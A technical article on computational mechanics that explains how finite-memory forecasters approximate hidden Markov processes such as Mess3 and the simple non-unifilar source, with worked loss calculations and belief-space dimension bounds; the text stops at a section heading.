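# Finite-memory approximations of processes with infinite statistical complexity

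## Why a small generator can demand infinite memory from its observer

A stochastic process is an endless sequence of random symbols in which past symbols can change the odds of future ones. To forecast such a sequence, an observer has to remember something about its past, such as the last symbol, a running count, or a list of probabilities. For some processes, a small amount of memory allows forecasts as good as those made from the whole past, but for many others no finite memory is enough, and a forecaster with finite memory can only approximate the best forecast. Computational mechanics, a field between physics and computer science that measures the structure of a process by the memory needed to predict it, studies how to build such approximations and how much accuracy they lose.

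The second group includes some simple processes. A machine with two or three internal states and a handful of fixed probabilities can produce a sequence that no forecaster with finite memory can predict optimally, even one who knows all of those probabilities exactly.

### A generator with three states

The generator is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among a finite set of hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, specify such a model by its states, its alphabet and one square matrix T(x) for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Adding the matrices for all the symbols gives T, which contains the probabilities of moving between states regardless of the symbol emitted. The row of probabilities π that satisfies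 π = πT gives the long-run share of time the model spends in each state.

Mess3 is a model of this sort with three states, A, B and C, and three symbols with the same names. At each step the hidden state stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The symbol then names the new state with probability 0.85, and names each of the other two with probability 0.075. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small neural network on sequences from exactly this model. Its matrix for the symbol A is:

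| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from B | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from C | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The top left entry is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability of staying in A and then emitting the symbol A. The entry beside it is 0.05 × 0.075, the probability of moving to B and then emitting A. Exchanging the letters gives the matrices for B and C, and by symmetry π is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

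Suppose that Mess3 is in state A and emits the symbol A. It has almost certainly stayed in A, but it may have moved to B or C, so the symbol does not determine its next state. A model is unifilar when the current state and the next symbol together always determine the next state, so Mess3 is not unifilar. Shai and colleagues also use a unifilar three-state model, the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, and starts again. Once an observer finds out where that model is in its cycle, they can track its state from then on. An observer of Mess3 can never be certain of its state.

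### What the observer has to track

Shai and colleagues point out that forecasting a hidden Markov model requires both learning the matrices and working out from the symbols which state the model is in now. An observer who already knows the matrices must still infer the current state, and it is this inference that takes memory.

All that the observer can know about the current state is a probability for each possibility, given the symbols so far. This list of probabilities is the mixed state, or belief state, written as a row η. Bayes' rule says how to revise it. On seeing x, the observer multiplies η by the matrix for x and rescales the result:

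η′ = ηT(x) / Pr(x | η), where Pr(x | η) is the sum of the entries of ηT(x).

The divisor is also the probability that the observer had assigned to x beforehand, so the same calculation yields the forecast.

For Mess3, the observer revises its belief in two steps. It first accounts for the hidden move by replacing each state's probability p with 0.85p + 0.05, which brings the three probabilities closer together. It then multiplies the probability of the state that the symbol names by 0.85 and the other two by 0.075, and rescales all three to sum to one.

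Suppose an observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees the symbol A. Blurring leaves this belief unchanged because it is even. The multiplication then gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by the sum, 1/3, gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Now a B arrives. Blurring gives (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375). Multiplying by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085), and rescaling gives the belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The sum before rescaling, 0.1632, is the probability the observer had given to a B, about one in six, so the B was a surprise. Either the state has moved to B or the symbol was misleading, and the observer now considers the move more likely. A second A would instead have raised the probability of state A to 0.975.

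It is natural to hope that this list of beliefs closes up, so that after a while the observer only revisits old ones. For Mess3 it never does, and whole-number arithmetic is enough to prove it. Write a belief as a ratio of whole numbers a : b : c with sum s. Apart from a common factor, the symbol A turns it into

34(17a + s) : 3(17b + s) : 3(17c + s).

The first number is a multiple of 17. The other two are not, because s is never a multiple of 17. It starts at 3, for the ratio 1 : 1 : 1, and each update multiplies it by 6 and adds or subtracts a multiple of 17. The symbols B and C work the same way, with the places exchanged. In the example above, the ratios run 1 : 1 : 1, then 34 : 3 : 3, then 1854 : 3094 : 273, where 3094 is 17 × 182. The position of the multiple of 17 therefore identifies the latest symbol. Anyone who knows the exact belief can undo that update, identify the previous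 symbol in the same way, and continue back to the beginning. Two different strings therefore never lead to the same belief, and the observer never holds the same belief twice. There are three possible beliefs after one symbol, nine after two, and about 3.5 billion after twenty.

The present belief and the next symbol determine the next belief, so the beliefs form a unifilar model of the same process, which Jurgens and Crutchfield call its mixed-state presentation. An observer who sees only the symbols can follow this model from state to state, which is impossible with the original three-state machine, but the model has infinitely many states.

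### Which distinctions matter

Infinitely many beliefs need not require infinite memory, because many of them can lead to the same forecast. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, construct a two-state model with an uncountable set of beliefs, all of which assign the same probability to the next symbol. The process is a biased coin, so an observer who tracks those beliefs predicts no better than one who remembers nothing.

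The memory an observer needs therefore depends on how many different forecasts there are. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two pasts into the same class, called a causal state, whenever they give the same probabilities to every possible future. The paper proves that the causal states are the smallest set of states from which one can predict as well as from the entire past, and that no other set of the same size predicts as well. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine.

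The memory a set of states requires is the Shannon entropy of their probabilities p, −Σ p log₂ p. This is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the current state. A state with probability near zero adds almost nothing to the entropy. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states, in bits.

The minimum holds only among predictors. A generator can be much smaller because it is already in its state and does not have to work it out from the symbols. In Mess3, for example, a belief η gives the next symbol x a probability of 0.11375 + 0.65875η(x), where η(x) is the probability that η gives to state x. Any two different beliefs therefore give different probabilities for the next symbol, so none of the billions counted above can be merged. Jurgens and Crutchfield propose this sort of test in their 2020 paper, but note that a general theory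 of when an infinite set of beliefs is minimal remains open.

### Finite, countable and unbounded memory

The Zero-One-Random process has three causal states, one for each place in its cycle. They are equally likely, so its statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. An observer who joins in the middle passes through intermediate beliefs before finding the process's place in the cycle. These beliefs are transient causal states, which *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes as the computational effort of synchronizing with the recurrent states. That effort can be considerable, as in a process studied by Shai and colleagues that emits two random bits and then a third that records whether the two differ. It has five hidden states and 36 beliefs, only five of which recur. Transient states add nothing to the statistical complexity, which depends only on the long-run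 probabilities of the causal states.

A process can have infinitely many causal states without having infinite complexity. *The Calculi of Emergence* (Crutchfield, 1994) gives an example with two hidden states, here called U and V. At each step, the next state is equally likely to be U or V. From U, the model emits a 1 whether it stays in U or moves to V. From V, it emits a 1 if it stays and a 0 if it moves to U. An observer who sees a 0 therefore knows that the model is now in U, but later 1s leave the state uncertain. After n 1s since the last 0, the observer gives V a probability of n/(n + 1) and expects a 0 next with probability n/(2(n + 1)). The probability of a 0 starts at zero, then rises through 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5 towards 1/2 as n increases.

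Each value of the count n requires a different forecast, so each is a causal state, and n has no upper limit. But long runs of 1s are rare. The probability of the count n is (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺², and the entropy of this distribution is about 2.71 bits. The count is ten or more only about 0.6% of the time, so an observer who stopped counting at ten would seldom be wrong by much. Crutchfield also shows that the infinite machine can be described briefly as a single state with a counter that goes up by one at each 1 and returns to zero at each 0, so the instructions for optimal prediction can be short even when the storage they require is unlimited.

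An observer's beliefs about Mess3 spread over an uncountable set of distinct forecasts, with no rare tail to cut off. Jurgens and Crutchfield explain that the statistical complexity diverges in such cases. If the triangle of possible beliefs is divided into cells, the entropy of the occupied cells keeps growing as the cells shrink, and the rate of growth defines a fractal dimension. This divergence is usual for models that are not unifilar, and their statistical complexity is finite only in special cases.

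The two authors vary the two probabilities behind Mess3 to show how special the finite cases are. If the symbol indicates each state with probability 1/3, whatever the true state, it carries no information and the belief stays at the centre of the triangle. If the hidden state moves to each other state with probability 1/3, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and only three beliefs remain. All three give each next symbol equal probability, so the process is a fair three-sided die. If either probability moves slightly off 1/3 while the other stays away from it, the number of beliefs is infinite again.

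A Mess3 belief consists of three numbers that add up to one. Tracking them exactly takes infinite memory, but a laptop rounds them to fit in a few bytes and still produces excellent forecasts. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible beliefs, so the laptop is already a finite-memory approximation. The question is how coarse the rounding can be before the forecasts get worse.

### How much there is to know

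The entropy rate of a process is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the whole past is known, so no amount of memory lets a forecaster get below it. For a finite unifilar model, it equals the uncertainty of the next symbol in each state, averaged over the states. The same formula gives a wrong answer for a model that is not unifilar, because the observer does not know the state. Blackwell (1957) found the correct replacement in *The entropy of functions of finite-state Markov chains*, decades before causal states were defined. His formula averages over the observer's possible beliefs about the state, and there can be infinitely many of these. Marcus, Petersen and Weissman, in *Entropy of Hidden Markov Processes and Connections to Dynamical Systems*, describe this average as the integral of a very simple function over what is typically a very complicated distribution.

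The entropy rate can still be bounded by two simpler quantities. *Approximations for the Entropy for Functions of Markov Chains* (Birch, 1962) uses the uncertainty about the next symbol given a short stretch of preceding symbols as the upper bound. The lower bound is the same uncertainty when the observer also knows the hidden state at the start of the stretch. For Mess3, a stretch of one symbol already places the entropy rate between 1.11 and 1.24 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for three equally likely symbols.

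The lower figure also implies a minimum rate of memory growth. The exact belief preserves the entire string of symbols, so after L symbols its entropy equals that of the string, which is at least L times the entropy rate. An observer who starts from even odds and tracks the belief exactly therefore needs, on average, more than 1.1 bits of additional memory per symbol for as long as the sequence lasts.

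Against this stands the amount that the past can possibly reveal about the future. The mutual information between two variables is the average drop in uncertainty about one of them on learning the other. The excess entropy is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. For a process with an n-state generator it cannot exceed log₂ n bits, and the proof takes three steps. Once the generator's present state is given, the past has no further bearing on the future, because whatever influence it has passes through that state. The past therefore cannot be more informative about the future than the state itself is:

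I[past; future] ≤ I[state; future].

The generator's state cannot convey more information than its own entropy. If there are n possible states, that entropy is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. Only generators with infinitely many states can therefore have infinite excess entropy, and some of them do.

The Zero-One-Random process attains the bound. Its past reveals the position in the cycle, and its future depends on the past only through that position. The excess entropy and the statistical complexity are both 1.585 bits, so everything the observer stores helps predict the future. In Crutchfield's two-state example, the observer stores 2.71 bits to capture at most one bit of information about the future.

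For Mess3, the ratio of the observer's memory to the useful information it holds grows without limit. The general bound on the excess entropy is again 1.585 bits, but it can be tightened. Future symbols depend on the present state only through the next state, and even knowing the present state exactly would reduce the uncertainty about the next one only from 1.585 bits to 0.569. The excess entropy is therefore at most 1.02 bits. The observer's memory grows by more than that with each new symbol, although the useful information in it never exceeds 1.02 bits.

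The gap is even more extreme if the hidden state of Mess3 moves to each other state with probability 0.33 and stays with probability 0.34, while the symbol probabilities in each state are unchanged. The current state is then almost no help in predicting the next, and by the same argument the excess entropy is below 0.00015 bits. Yet the beliefs that follow an A, a B and a C lie in three separate clusters, each cluster divides into three smaller ones according to the symbol before, and so on without end. Every belief still gives slightly different odds for the next symbol, so the statistical complexity is infinite. A forecaster who kept no memory and always gave each symbol probability 1/3 would lose less than 0.00015 bits per symbol.

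## How the loss from limited memory is measured

To compare forecasters with different memories, we need to measure how much worse their predictions are because their memory is limited, and how much memory they use. Each quantity has more than one reasonable definition, and the choice can change which memory looks best.

The information a forecaster keeps about the past is called a feature. A feature can be any function of the symbols so far, possibly with some randomness, such as the last symbol or a belief rounded to two decimal places. The forecaster cannot tell apart pasts that share a feature value, so it must give them all the same forecast.

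### Loss on the next symbol

Log loss scores a forecast by the probability q that it gave to the symbol that then occurred. The penalty is −log₂ q, so a symbol forecast at 1/2 costs one bit and a symbol forecast at 1/8 costs three. A forecaster who knows the whole past and uses it perfectly pays the entropy rate h on average. One who knows only the feature does best by averaging the ideal forecasts over all the pasts that share its value, and then pays H[next | feature], the uncertainty about the next symbol given the feature. The one-step loss is the difference:

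I[past; next | feature] = H[next | feature] − H[next | past, feature] = H[next | feature] − h.

The last step holds because the feature adds no information for someone who already knows the past. The lost information appears as extra randomness. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, a study of how entropy estimates converge, shows that observers overestimate how random a process is when they miss some of its structure.

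The same quantity is an average distance between forecasts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

is the extra log loss from forecasting with Q when the symbols really follow P. Let P be the ideal forecast from a particular past and Q the forecast from its feature, and average D over all pasts. The logarithm splits into two terms. The one with P averages to −h, and the one with Q averages to H[next | feature], so the total is again the one-step loss.

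A real predictor may also make poor use of what it has stored. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, prove that a predictor's excess log loss equals the one-step loss of its memory plus the average divergence between the best forecast from that memory and the predictor's own forecast. Better training can remove the divergence, but reducing the one-step loss requires a better memory.

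### Loss on the whole future

Replacing the next symbol with the entire future gives the whole-future loss, I[past; future | feature]. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, derive it from the average divergence between forecasts of the whole future, and show that

I[past; future | feature] = E − I[feature; future],

where E is the excess entropy. The loss is zero for a feature that separates all the causal states, and E for a forecaster with no memory. It is only useful when E is finite, as it is for every process with a finite generator.

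The whole-future loss is never smaller than the one-step loss. The chain rule for information splits the whole-future loss into one nonnegative term for each future symbol, and the term for the next symbol is the one-step loss. Each later term measures how much information the forgotten past adds about that symbol once the feature and the future symbols before it are known.

The two losses can rank features in opposite orders. Feng and Meng study a source in which each bit copies the bit a fixed number of places earlier, with some chance of a flip. With a delay of three places and a flip probability of 1/4, each remembered bit gives 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits of information about its copy, and E is three times that, 0.566 bits. A forecaster who keeps only the bit from three places back has all the information relevant to the next symbol, so the one-step loss is zero. But they have discarded the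 two bits that help predict later symbols, so the whole-future loss is 0.377 bits. A forecaster who keeps only the two latest bits knows nothing about the next symbol and has the largest possible one-step loss, 0.189 bits. Their whole-future loss is also 0.189 bits, half the first forecaster's.

Causal states are optimal for predicting futures of every length, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call the hardest job. The copying source has eight causal states, one for each combination of the last three bits, but two memory states are enough to predict the next symbol perfectly.

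But a forecaster who keeps only the bit from three places back cannot update it to the bit needed one step later, because they never stored that bit. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*, prove that if a feature has no one-step loss, and its new value is always determined by its old value and the new symbol, then it has no whole-future loss either. The forecaster can predict the next symbol optimally, update the feature, and repeat. Multiplying these forecasts gives the correct probability for a future of any length.

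Jenkinson Alvarez (2026), in *Prediction Is Not a Sufficient Memory State*, finds the same gap in ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear predictor. With d inputs and p outputs, the current predictor consists of dp numbers, but updating it exactly on new data requires d(d + 1)/2 more.

If the forecaster can update a feature in this way but the feature has some one-step loss, the chain rule gives the weaker guarantee that the information lost about the next T symbols is at most T times the one-step loss.

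### A worked case: the simple non-unifilar source

Crutchfield's two-state example is now usually called the simple non-unifilar source. In *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) treat it as a renewal process, a series of events separated by independent random intervals. Here the events are the 0s, and n is again the number of 1s since the last 0.

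The forecasts and count probabilities given earlier follow from counting paths. After a 0 the model is in U, and it emits another 0 only when it returns there from V. It can emit n 1s in a row by staying in U, or by moving to V at any one of the n steps and staying there. Each of these n + 1 paths has probability 1/2ⁿ, so a run reaches length n with probability (n + 1)/2ⁿ. For a 0 to follow immediately, the model must have moved to V at one of the n steps and then return to U, which gives n paths of probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ each. Dividing the second total by the first gives the chance of a 0 after n 1s, n/(2(n + 1)). The long-run probability that the count is n is proportional to (n + 1)/2ⁿ. These values add up to 4, so the probability is (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺².

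With these probabilities, the entropy rate is 0.6779 bits. Marzen and Crutchfield's formula for the excess entropy gives 0.147 bits, far below the one-bit limit for any two-state generator.

Now merge every count from two upward into one memory state. The states "zero", "one" and "two or more" have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the memory has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The chances of a 0 next are 0, 1/4 and 3/8, and the uncertainty about the next symbol is

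(1/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 0.8113) + (1/2 × 0.9544) = 0.6800 bits.

The one-step loss is therefore about 0.0022 bits. All of it comes from the merged state, where the forecaster always puts the chance of a 0 at 3/8. After exactly two 1s, the true chance is 1/3 and the loss is 0.0054 bits. After three 1s, the forecast is exactly right. As the run lengthens, the true chance approaches 1/2 and the loss approaches 0.047 bits, but such runs are rare. The whole-future loss is slightly larger, about 0.003 bits, so three states capture about 98% of the information the past contains about the future.

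The table gives the result of merging at other points.

| Memory states | Entropy of memory (bits) | Uncertainty about next symbol (bits) | One-step loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one (no memory) | 0 | 0.8113 | 0.1334 |
| 0; 1 or more | 0.81 | 0.6887 | 0.0109 |
| 0; 1; 2 or more | 1.50 | 0.6800 | 0.0022 |
| 0; 1; 2; 3 or more | 1.98 | 0.6784 | 0.0006 |
| every count | 2.71 | 0.6779 | 0 |

This case, with infinitely many causal states but finite statistical complexity, is easy because the states that a forecaster merges are improbable and have nearly the same forecasts. Mess3 does not have a tail of such states to merge.

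### Three ways to count memory

A device needs room for every memory state, however rarely it occurs, so the number of states is the measure that matters to someone building one. Feng and Meng define the memory of a machine with K states as log₂ K bits, rounded up. By this measure, the full count in the last row of the table requires infinite memory.

Statistical complexity measures memory by its entropy, which is at most log₂ K for K states and is lower when some states are rarer than others. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) bounds the number of states and their entropy separately, because the two can grow at different rates as the permitted loss shrinks.

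A third measure is the information that the memory holds about the past, I[past; feature]. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) points out that this equals the entropy of the memory state unless the state depends on chance as well as on the past.

A two-state memory for the simple non-unifilar source gives a different value for each of the three measures. Suppose a forecaster records "low" when the count is zero and "high" when it is two or more, and tosses a fair coin to choose between them when it is one. Two states need one bit of storage. "Low" has probability 3/8 and "high" 5/8, so the entropy is 0.954 bits. The forecaster tosses the coin a quarter of the time, so 0.25 bits of that entropy come from the coin tosses. The remaining 0.704 bits are information about the past.

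Rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, justifies counting a noisy memory as smaller, even though the coin's result also takes up space. An encoder that compresses a long batch of independent pasts together can do as well as the noisy memory, on average, while using only about 0.704 bits per past. A forecaster who has one past and must act on it now cannot work in batches, so for them this measure is a lower limit on the storage they need. The curve of least memory against permitted loss uses this measure.

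### From log loss to wrong guesses

Many users of a forecast want a single best guess and care only about how often it is wrong. Fano's inequality connects this error rate to log loss. If e is the probability of a wrong guess and the alphabet has k symbols, then

H[next | feature] ≤ h₂(e) + e log₂(k − 1),

where h₂(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The proof, which *Quantum information theory* sets out in a few lines, splits the uncertainty about the next symbol into two parts. Learning whether the guess was right resolves at most h₂(e) bits. If it was right, nothing remains uncertain. If it was wrong, which happens with probability e, there are k − 1 symbols left and at most log₂(k − 1) bits of uncertainty.

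High uncertainty therefore forces errors. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2023), in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning*, apply Fano's inequality to recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one symbol to the next. The uncertainty that remains given this state sets a minimum error rate, whatever the network's design. Merhav (2026), in *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime*, proves a version for decoders with finite memory that needs no probabilities. It replaces the entropy with the compressed length of a single sequence.

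The inequality gives only a lower limit on the error rate, and the true rate can be well above it, as it is for the simple non-unifilar source. Without memory, the uncertainty of 0.8113 bits implies an error rate of at least 25%. The three-state memory lowers this limit to 18.0%, and the full count lowers it to 17.9%. But the chance of a 0 never reaches 1/2, so the best guess is always 1, and all three forecasters are wrong 25% of the time. *Memory Prediction Excess* (2026) measures the value of the past by how much it improves the best guess. By that measure the past of this process has no value, but knowing it still reduces uncertainty by 0.133 bits per symbol, which is useful to someone who needs probabilities, such as a gambler or a designer of compression software.

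Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small, gives a limit in the other direction. If the one-step loss is ℓ bits, the forecast probability of any symbol differs from the ideal one by at most √(ℓ ln 2 / 2) on average, and the error rate exceeds the optimum by at most twice that amount. For the three-state memory, the bound on the probabilities is 0.027, and the actual average difference is 1/64, or about 0.016.

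### Why small losses add up

A forecaster who relies on the three-state memory loses 0.0022 bits at every step. This is negligible for one forecast, but the total reaches one bit after about 460 symbols and 21.7 bits after 10,000. A difference of 21.7 bits means that the exact forecaster gave the observed sequence a probability over three million times higher. With a sequence that long, it is normally easy to tell which of the two sets of forecasts is exact.

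Long-range forecasts can go wrong much sooner. Suppose exactly two 1s have followed the last 0. The true probability that the next 20 symbols are all 1s is then 7.3 in a million. A forecaster with the three-state memory can work out the hidden state once and then follow the original two-state model. The chance of being in V is 3/4 in the merged state, so this method gives 5.7 in a million, which is fairly close. If the forecaster instead chains their own one-step forecasts together, they stay in the merged state and raise 5/8 to the 20th power. This gives 83 in a million, more than eleven times too high.

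Both calculations use the same memory and have the same one-step loss. Chaining the forecasts repeats the error of treating a long run like a short one, whereas the other method uses the approximate belief only once. A language model chains its forecasts when it generates text by feeding each sampled word back into a fixed-size state.

The memory required depends on whether the user limits the loss per symbol or the total loss. Feng and Meng compare these limits for generators with two hidden states in which every move and every symbol is always possible. If the user allows a fixed loss per symbol, the memory required does not depend on the length of the sequence. If the total loss over T symbols must stay below ε, and the generator's output determines its memory state, the number of bits required grows in proportion to log(T/ε).

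## Dividing the belief space into finitely many cells

Rounding beliefs to a fixed number of decimal places divides the space of possible beliefs into small cells and treats all the beliefs in a cell as the same. For a hidden Markov model with n states, the observer first chooses a size ε and divides the belief space into cells within which no state's probability varies by more than ε. They then update their exact belief with each symbol, as before, but pass on only the label of the cell that contains it. Finally, they forecast from the average belief in that cell, weighting each belief by how often it occurs. This average is the probability of each hidden state given the label, so it gives the best forecast possible from the label alone.

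The cell label is a function of the past, but a forecaster cannot always update it from the current label and the next symbol alone, because two beliefs in the same cell can move to different cells on the same symbol. The construction shows how many distinctions among beliefs a forecaster needs when it makes a forecast.

### How the number of cells grows

Let N(ε) be the number of cells of size ε that contain at least one of the beliefs an observer keeps returning near in the long run. If these beliefs filled a line, halving ε would double N(ε). If they filled a triangle, it would multiply N(ε) by four. Usually they leave gaps at every scale, and the growth has some other exponent. This exponent is the box-counting dimension D₀:

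D₀ = lim log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε → 0, so that N(ε) grows roughly as ε^(−D₀).

"Roughly" allows for factors that grow more slowly than any power of 1/ε.

The box-counting dimension gives a cell the same weight whether the observer's belief is there half the time or once in a million steps. The information dimension D₁ uses the entropy H(ε) of the cell label instead:

D₁ = lim H(ε) / log₂(1/ε), so that H(ε) grows roughly as D₁ log₂(1/ε).

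The entropy of N labels is at most log₂ N, so D₁ is never larger than D₀.

The Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself, shows the difference. Halving ε triples the number of occupied cells, so D₀ is log₂ 3, or 1.585. Suppose that beliefs fall in the three copies with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and that the same proportions hold within each copy at every scale. Each halving of ε adds only 0.922 bits to the entropy of the label, so D₁ is 0.922.

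For hidden Markov models, Jurgens and Crutchfield compute D₁ without counting cells. In a two-state model, beliefs lie on a line, and each new symbol brings any two of them closer by a factor of 2^(−λ) on average. After L symbols there are about 2^(hL) typical strings, where h is the entropy rate, and each string leads to a cluster of beliefs about 2^(−λL) wide. Identifying the cluster takes hL bits at a cell size of 2^(−λL), so D₁ = h/λ. If clusters from different pasts overlap, D₁ is smaller than h/λ. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) corrects the formula for overlap by measuring how quickly the belief loses information about the past that led to it.

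With more than two states, beliefs can contract at different rates in different directions, and the formula combines these rates with h. In Mess3, an update on the symbol x multiplies small areas of the triangle by det T(x)/p³, where p is the probability the observer gave to x. All three determinants are 0.00345. Birch's bounds, taken to three and four symbols, place the entropy rate between 1.142 and 1.147 bits, and their trend suggests 1.145. Areas therefore shrink by an average factor of 2^(−4.74) per symbol. The formula then gives an information dimension of at most 1 + 1.145/4.74, or about 1.24, regardless of how this shrinkage is divided between the two directions.

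A dimension describes how quickly prediction improves as cells are added, but not how much it can improve in total. When the symbols of Mess3 carry almost no information about the state, Jurgens and Crutchfield find that the beliefs form a tiny cluster whose dimension is close to two. A forecaster who used a single cell for the whole cluster would predict almost as well as one who tracked the exact beliefs.

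### How much a cell can lose

The whole-future loss of a cell label is hard to calculate directly because it involves futures of every length. The hidden state gives a simpler bound, as it did for the excess entropy. The past affects the future only through the current state, so the label cannot lose more information about the future than it loses about the state:

I[past; future | label] ≤ I[past; state | label].

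The right-hand side is the average divergence D(η‖η̄) between the exact belief η and the average belief η̄ of its cell. It also equals the average of H(η̄) − H(η), the increase in uncertainty about the state from knowing only the cell instead of the exact belief.

Each probability varies by at most ε within a cell, so the total variation distance between η and η̄, half the sum of the differences between their entries, is at most nε/2. Two distributions over n outcomes at distance t differ in entropy by at most t log₂(n − 1) + h₂(t). Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, proves this known result by drawing from both distributions in such a way that the outcomes differ with probability only t, then applying Fano's inequality. With t = nε/2, the bound on the loss is

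(nε/2) log₂(n − 1) + h₂(nε/2),

provided that nε/2 is at most 1 − 1/n. For small ε, the largest term is (nε/2) log₂(1/ε), so the loss is at most of order ε log(1/ε).

A different argument removes the logarithm. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the divergence in nats (units of 1.443 bits) satisfies

D(η‖η̄) ≤ Σ (ηᵢ − η̄ᵢ)² / η̄ᵢ.

The average of each term over a cell is the variance of one state's probability divided by that probability's mean. A random variable with mean m that lies between a and a + ε has variance at most (m − a)(a + ε − m). If a is not negative, this is at most εm. Each state therefore contributes at most ε, and the total loss is at most nε nats.

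The loss is much smaller if no state's probability ever comes close to zero. The variance is at most ε²/4, so if every belief gives every state a probability of at least c, the loss is at most nε²/(4c) nats. Halving the cell size then divides the bound by four instead of two.

This condition holds whenever every entry of the matrices T(x) is positive, because every update then leaves some probability on every state. In Mess3, the smallest probability an update can give a state is 0.00375/0.7725, or about 0.0049. With cells of size 0.001, the three bounds on the loss are 0.018 bits with the logarithm, 0.0043 bits without it, and 0.00022 bits using the minimum probability. The simple non-unifilar source does not meet the condition, since after seeing a 0 the observer is certain that the model is in U.

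The loss near the boundary can be of order ε. If two equally likely beliefs in a cell assign probabilities 0 and ε to the same state, merging them loses ε/2 bits from that state alone, because one belief rules out a state that is possible under the other.

### From cell size to memory

Combining these bounds with the two dimensions gives the upper limits on loss in the table, as functions of memory. They hold for large memories, up to constants and factors that vary more slowly than the expressions shown.

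| | Any beliefs | Beliefs that stay away from zero |
|---|---|---|
| N cells | N^(−1/D₀) | N^(−2/D₀) |
| Label entropy of H bits | 2^(−H/D₁) | 2^(−2H/D₁) |

The generator must have finitely many states, and the limits that define D₀ and D₁ must exist. The first row also requires D₀ > 0, and the second requires D₁ > 0. The bounds also apply to the one-step loss, since it is never larger than the whole-future loss.

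Predicting Mess3 perfectly requires unlimited memory. But in the long run, each halving of the permitted loss requires at most D₁/2 bits of additional memory, or about 0.62 bits, measured as label entropy.

Marzen and Crutchfield obtained the first general bounds of this kind in 2017. For a finite generator and cells of side ε, they conclude that a whole-future loss of d requires at most about (1/d)^D₀ features, with an entropy of about D₁ log(1/d). The middle column of the table gives these rates. For beliefs that stay away from zero, (1/d)^(D₀/2) features are enough, with an entropy of (D₁/2) log(1/d), as shown in the right-hand column.

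Their proof compares the forecasts of two beliefs in the same cell over the next L symbols. The resulting bound contains a term proportional to εL, which grows without limit as L increases. To cover the whole future, they exchange the order of the limits of small cells and long futures, but they give only a plausibility argument for this step. The bound through the hidden state does not depend on L, so it covers the whole future without the exchange.

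Marzen and Crutchfield mainly compare this approach with finite-order Markov models, which use the last L symbols as the feature. If the loss of such a model falls as e^(−λL) while the number of possible strings grows as e^(h₀L), reaching a loss of d takes about (1/d)^(h₀/λ) strings. The decay rate λ can be very small, even for a process with finitely many causal states, and the number of strings is then enormous. They combine the two bounds by taking the smaller of h₀/λ and D₀ as the exponent. For beliefs that stay away from zero, D₀/2 can replace D₀, so cells have the better guarantee in more cases than their formula suggests. The best division of the beliefs into N cells never has a greater loss than a model using N strings of recent symbols, because the belief contains all the information those symbols carry about the future.

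The paper estimates D₀ for three processes. Two are versions of Mess3 in which the symbol matches the hidden state with probability 0.6. The estimate is 1.8 when the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15, and 1.9 when that probability is 0.05. Both estimates use 30,000 beliefs and cells as small as 1/300. They may be somewhat low, because a set that filled the triangle would occupy at least 45,000 cells of that size, and 30,000 beliefs can occupy at most 30,000.

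The third process, "nond", has dimension zero, although its estimated dimension is 0.3. It emits a 0 only when it moves to one particular state, so each 0 reveals the state. During a run of 1s, the belief approaches a fixed limit, and each 1 multiplies the remaining distance by about 2/3. The number of occupied cells therefore grows in proportion to log(1/ε), which is slower than any positive power of 1/ε. Over the range of cell sizes in the paper, this growth is easy to mistake for a power law with a small positive exponent.

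For the simple non-unifilar source, the probability of V after n 1s is n/(n + 1). These values cluster near one closely enough to give D₀ = 1/2, so the general bound guarantees that the loss falls at least as fast as N^(−2). The loss actually falls exponentially with N, because beliefs near one follow long runs of 1s, which are exponentially rare. D₁ is zero, as it must be when the statistical complexity is finite.

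Marzen and Crutchfield also use these rates to predict how large a model a given amount of data can support. A sample of T symbols determines the loss only to within about 1/√T, so there is no reason to add states that reduce it by less than that. For an uncountable set of beliefs, their bound allows about T^(D₀/2) states. For the simple non-unifilar source, the expected number of states is proportional to log T, which they confirmed by using a Bayesian method to fit models to data generated from the source.

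### Nine cells for Mess3

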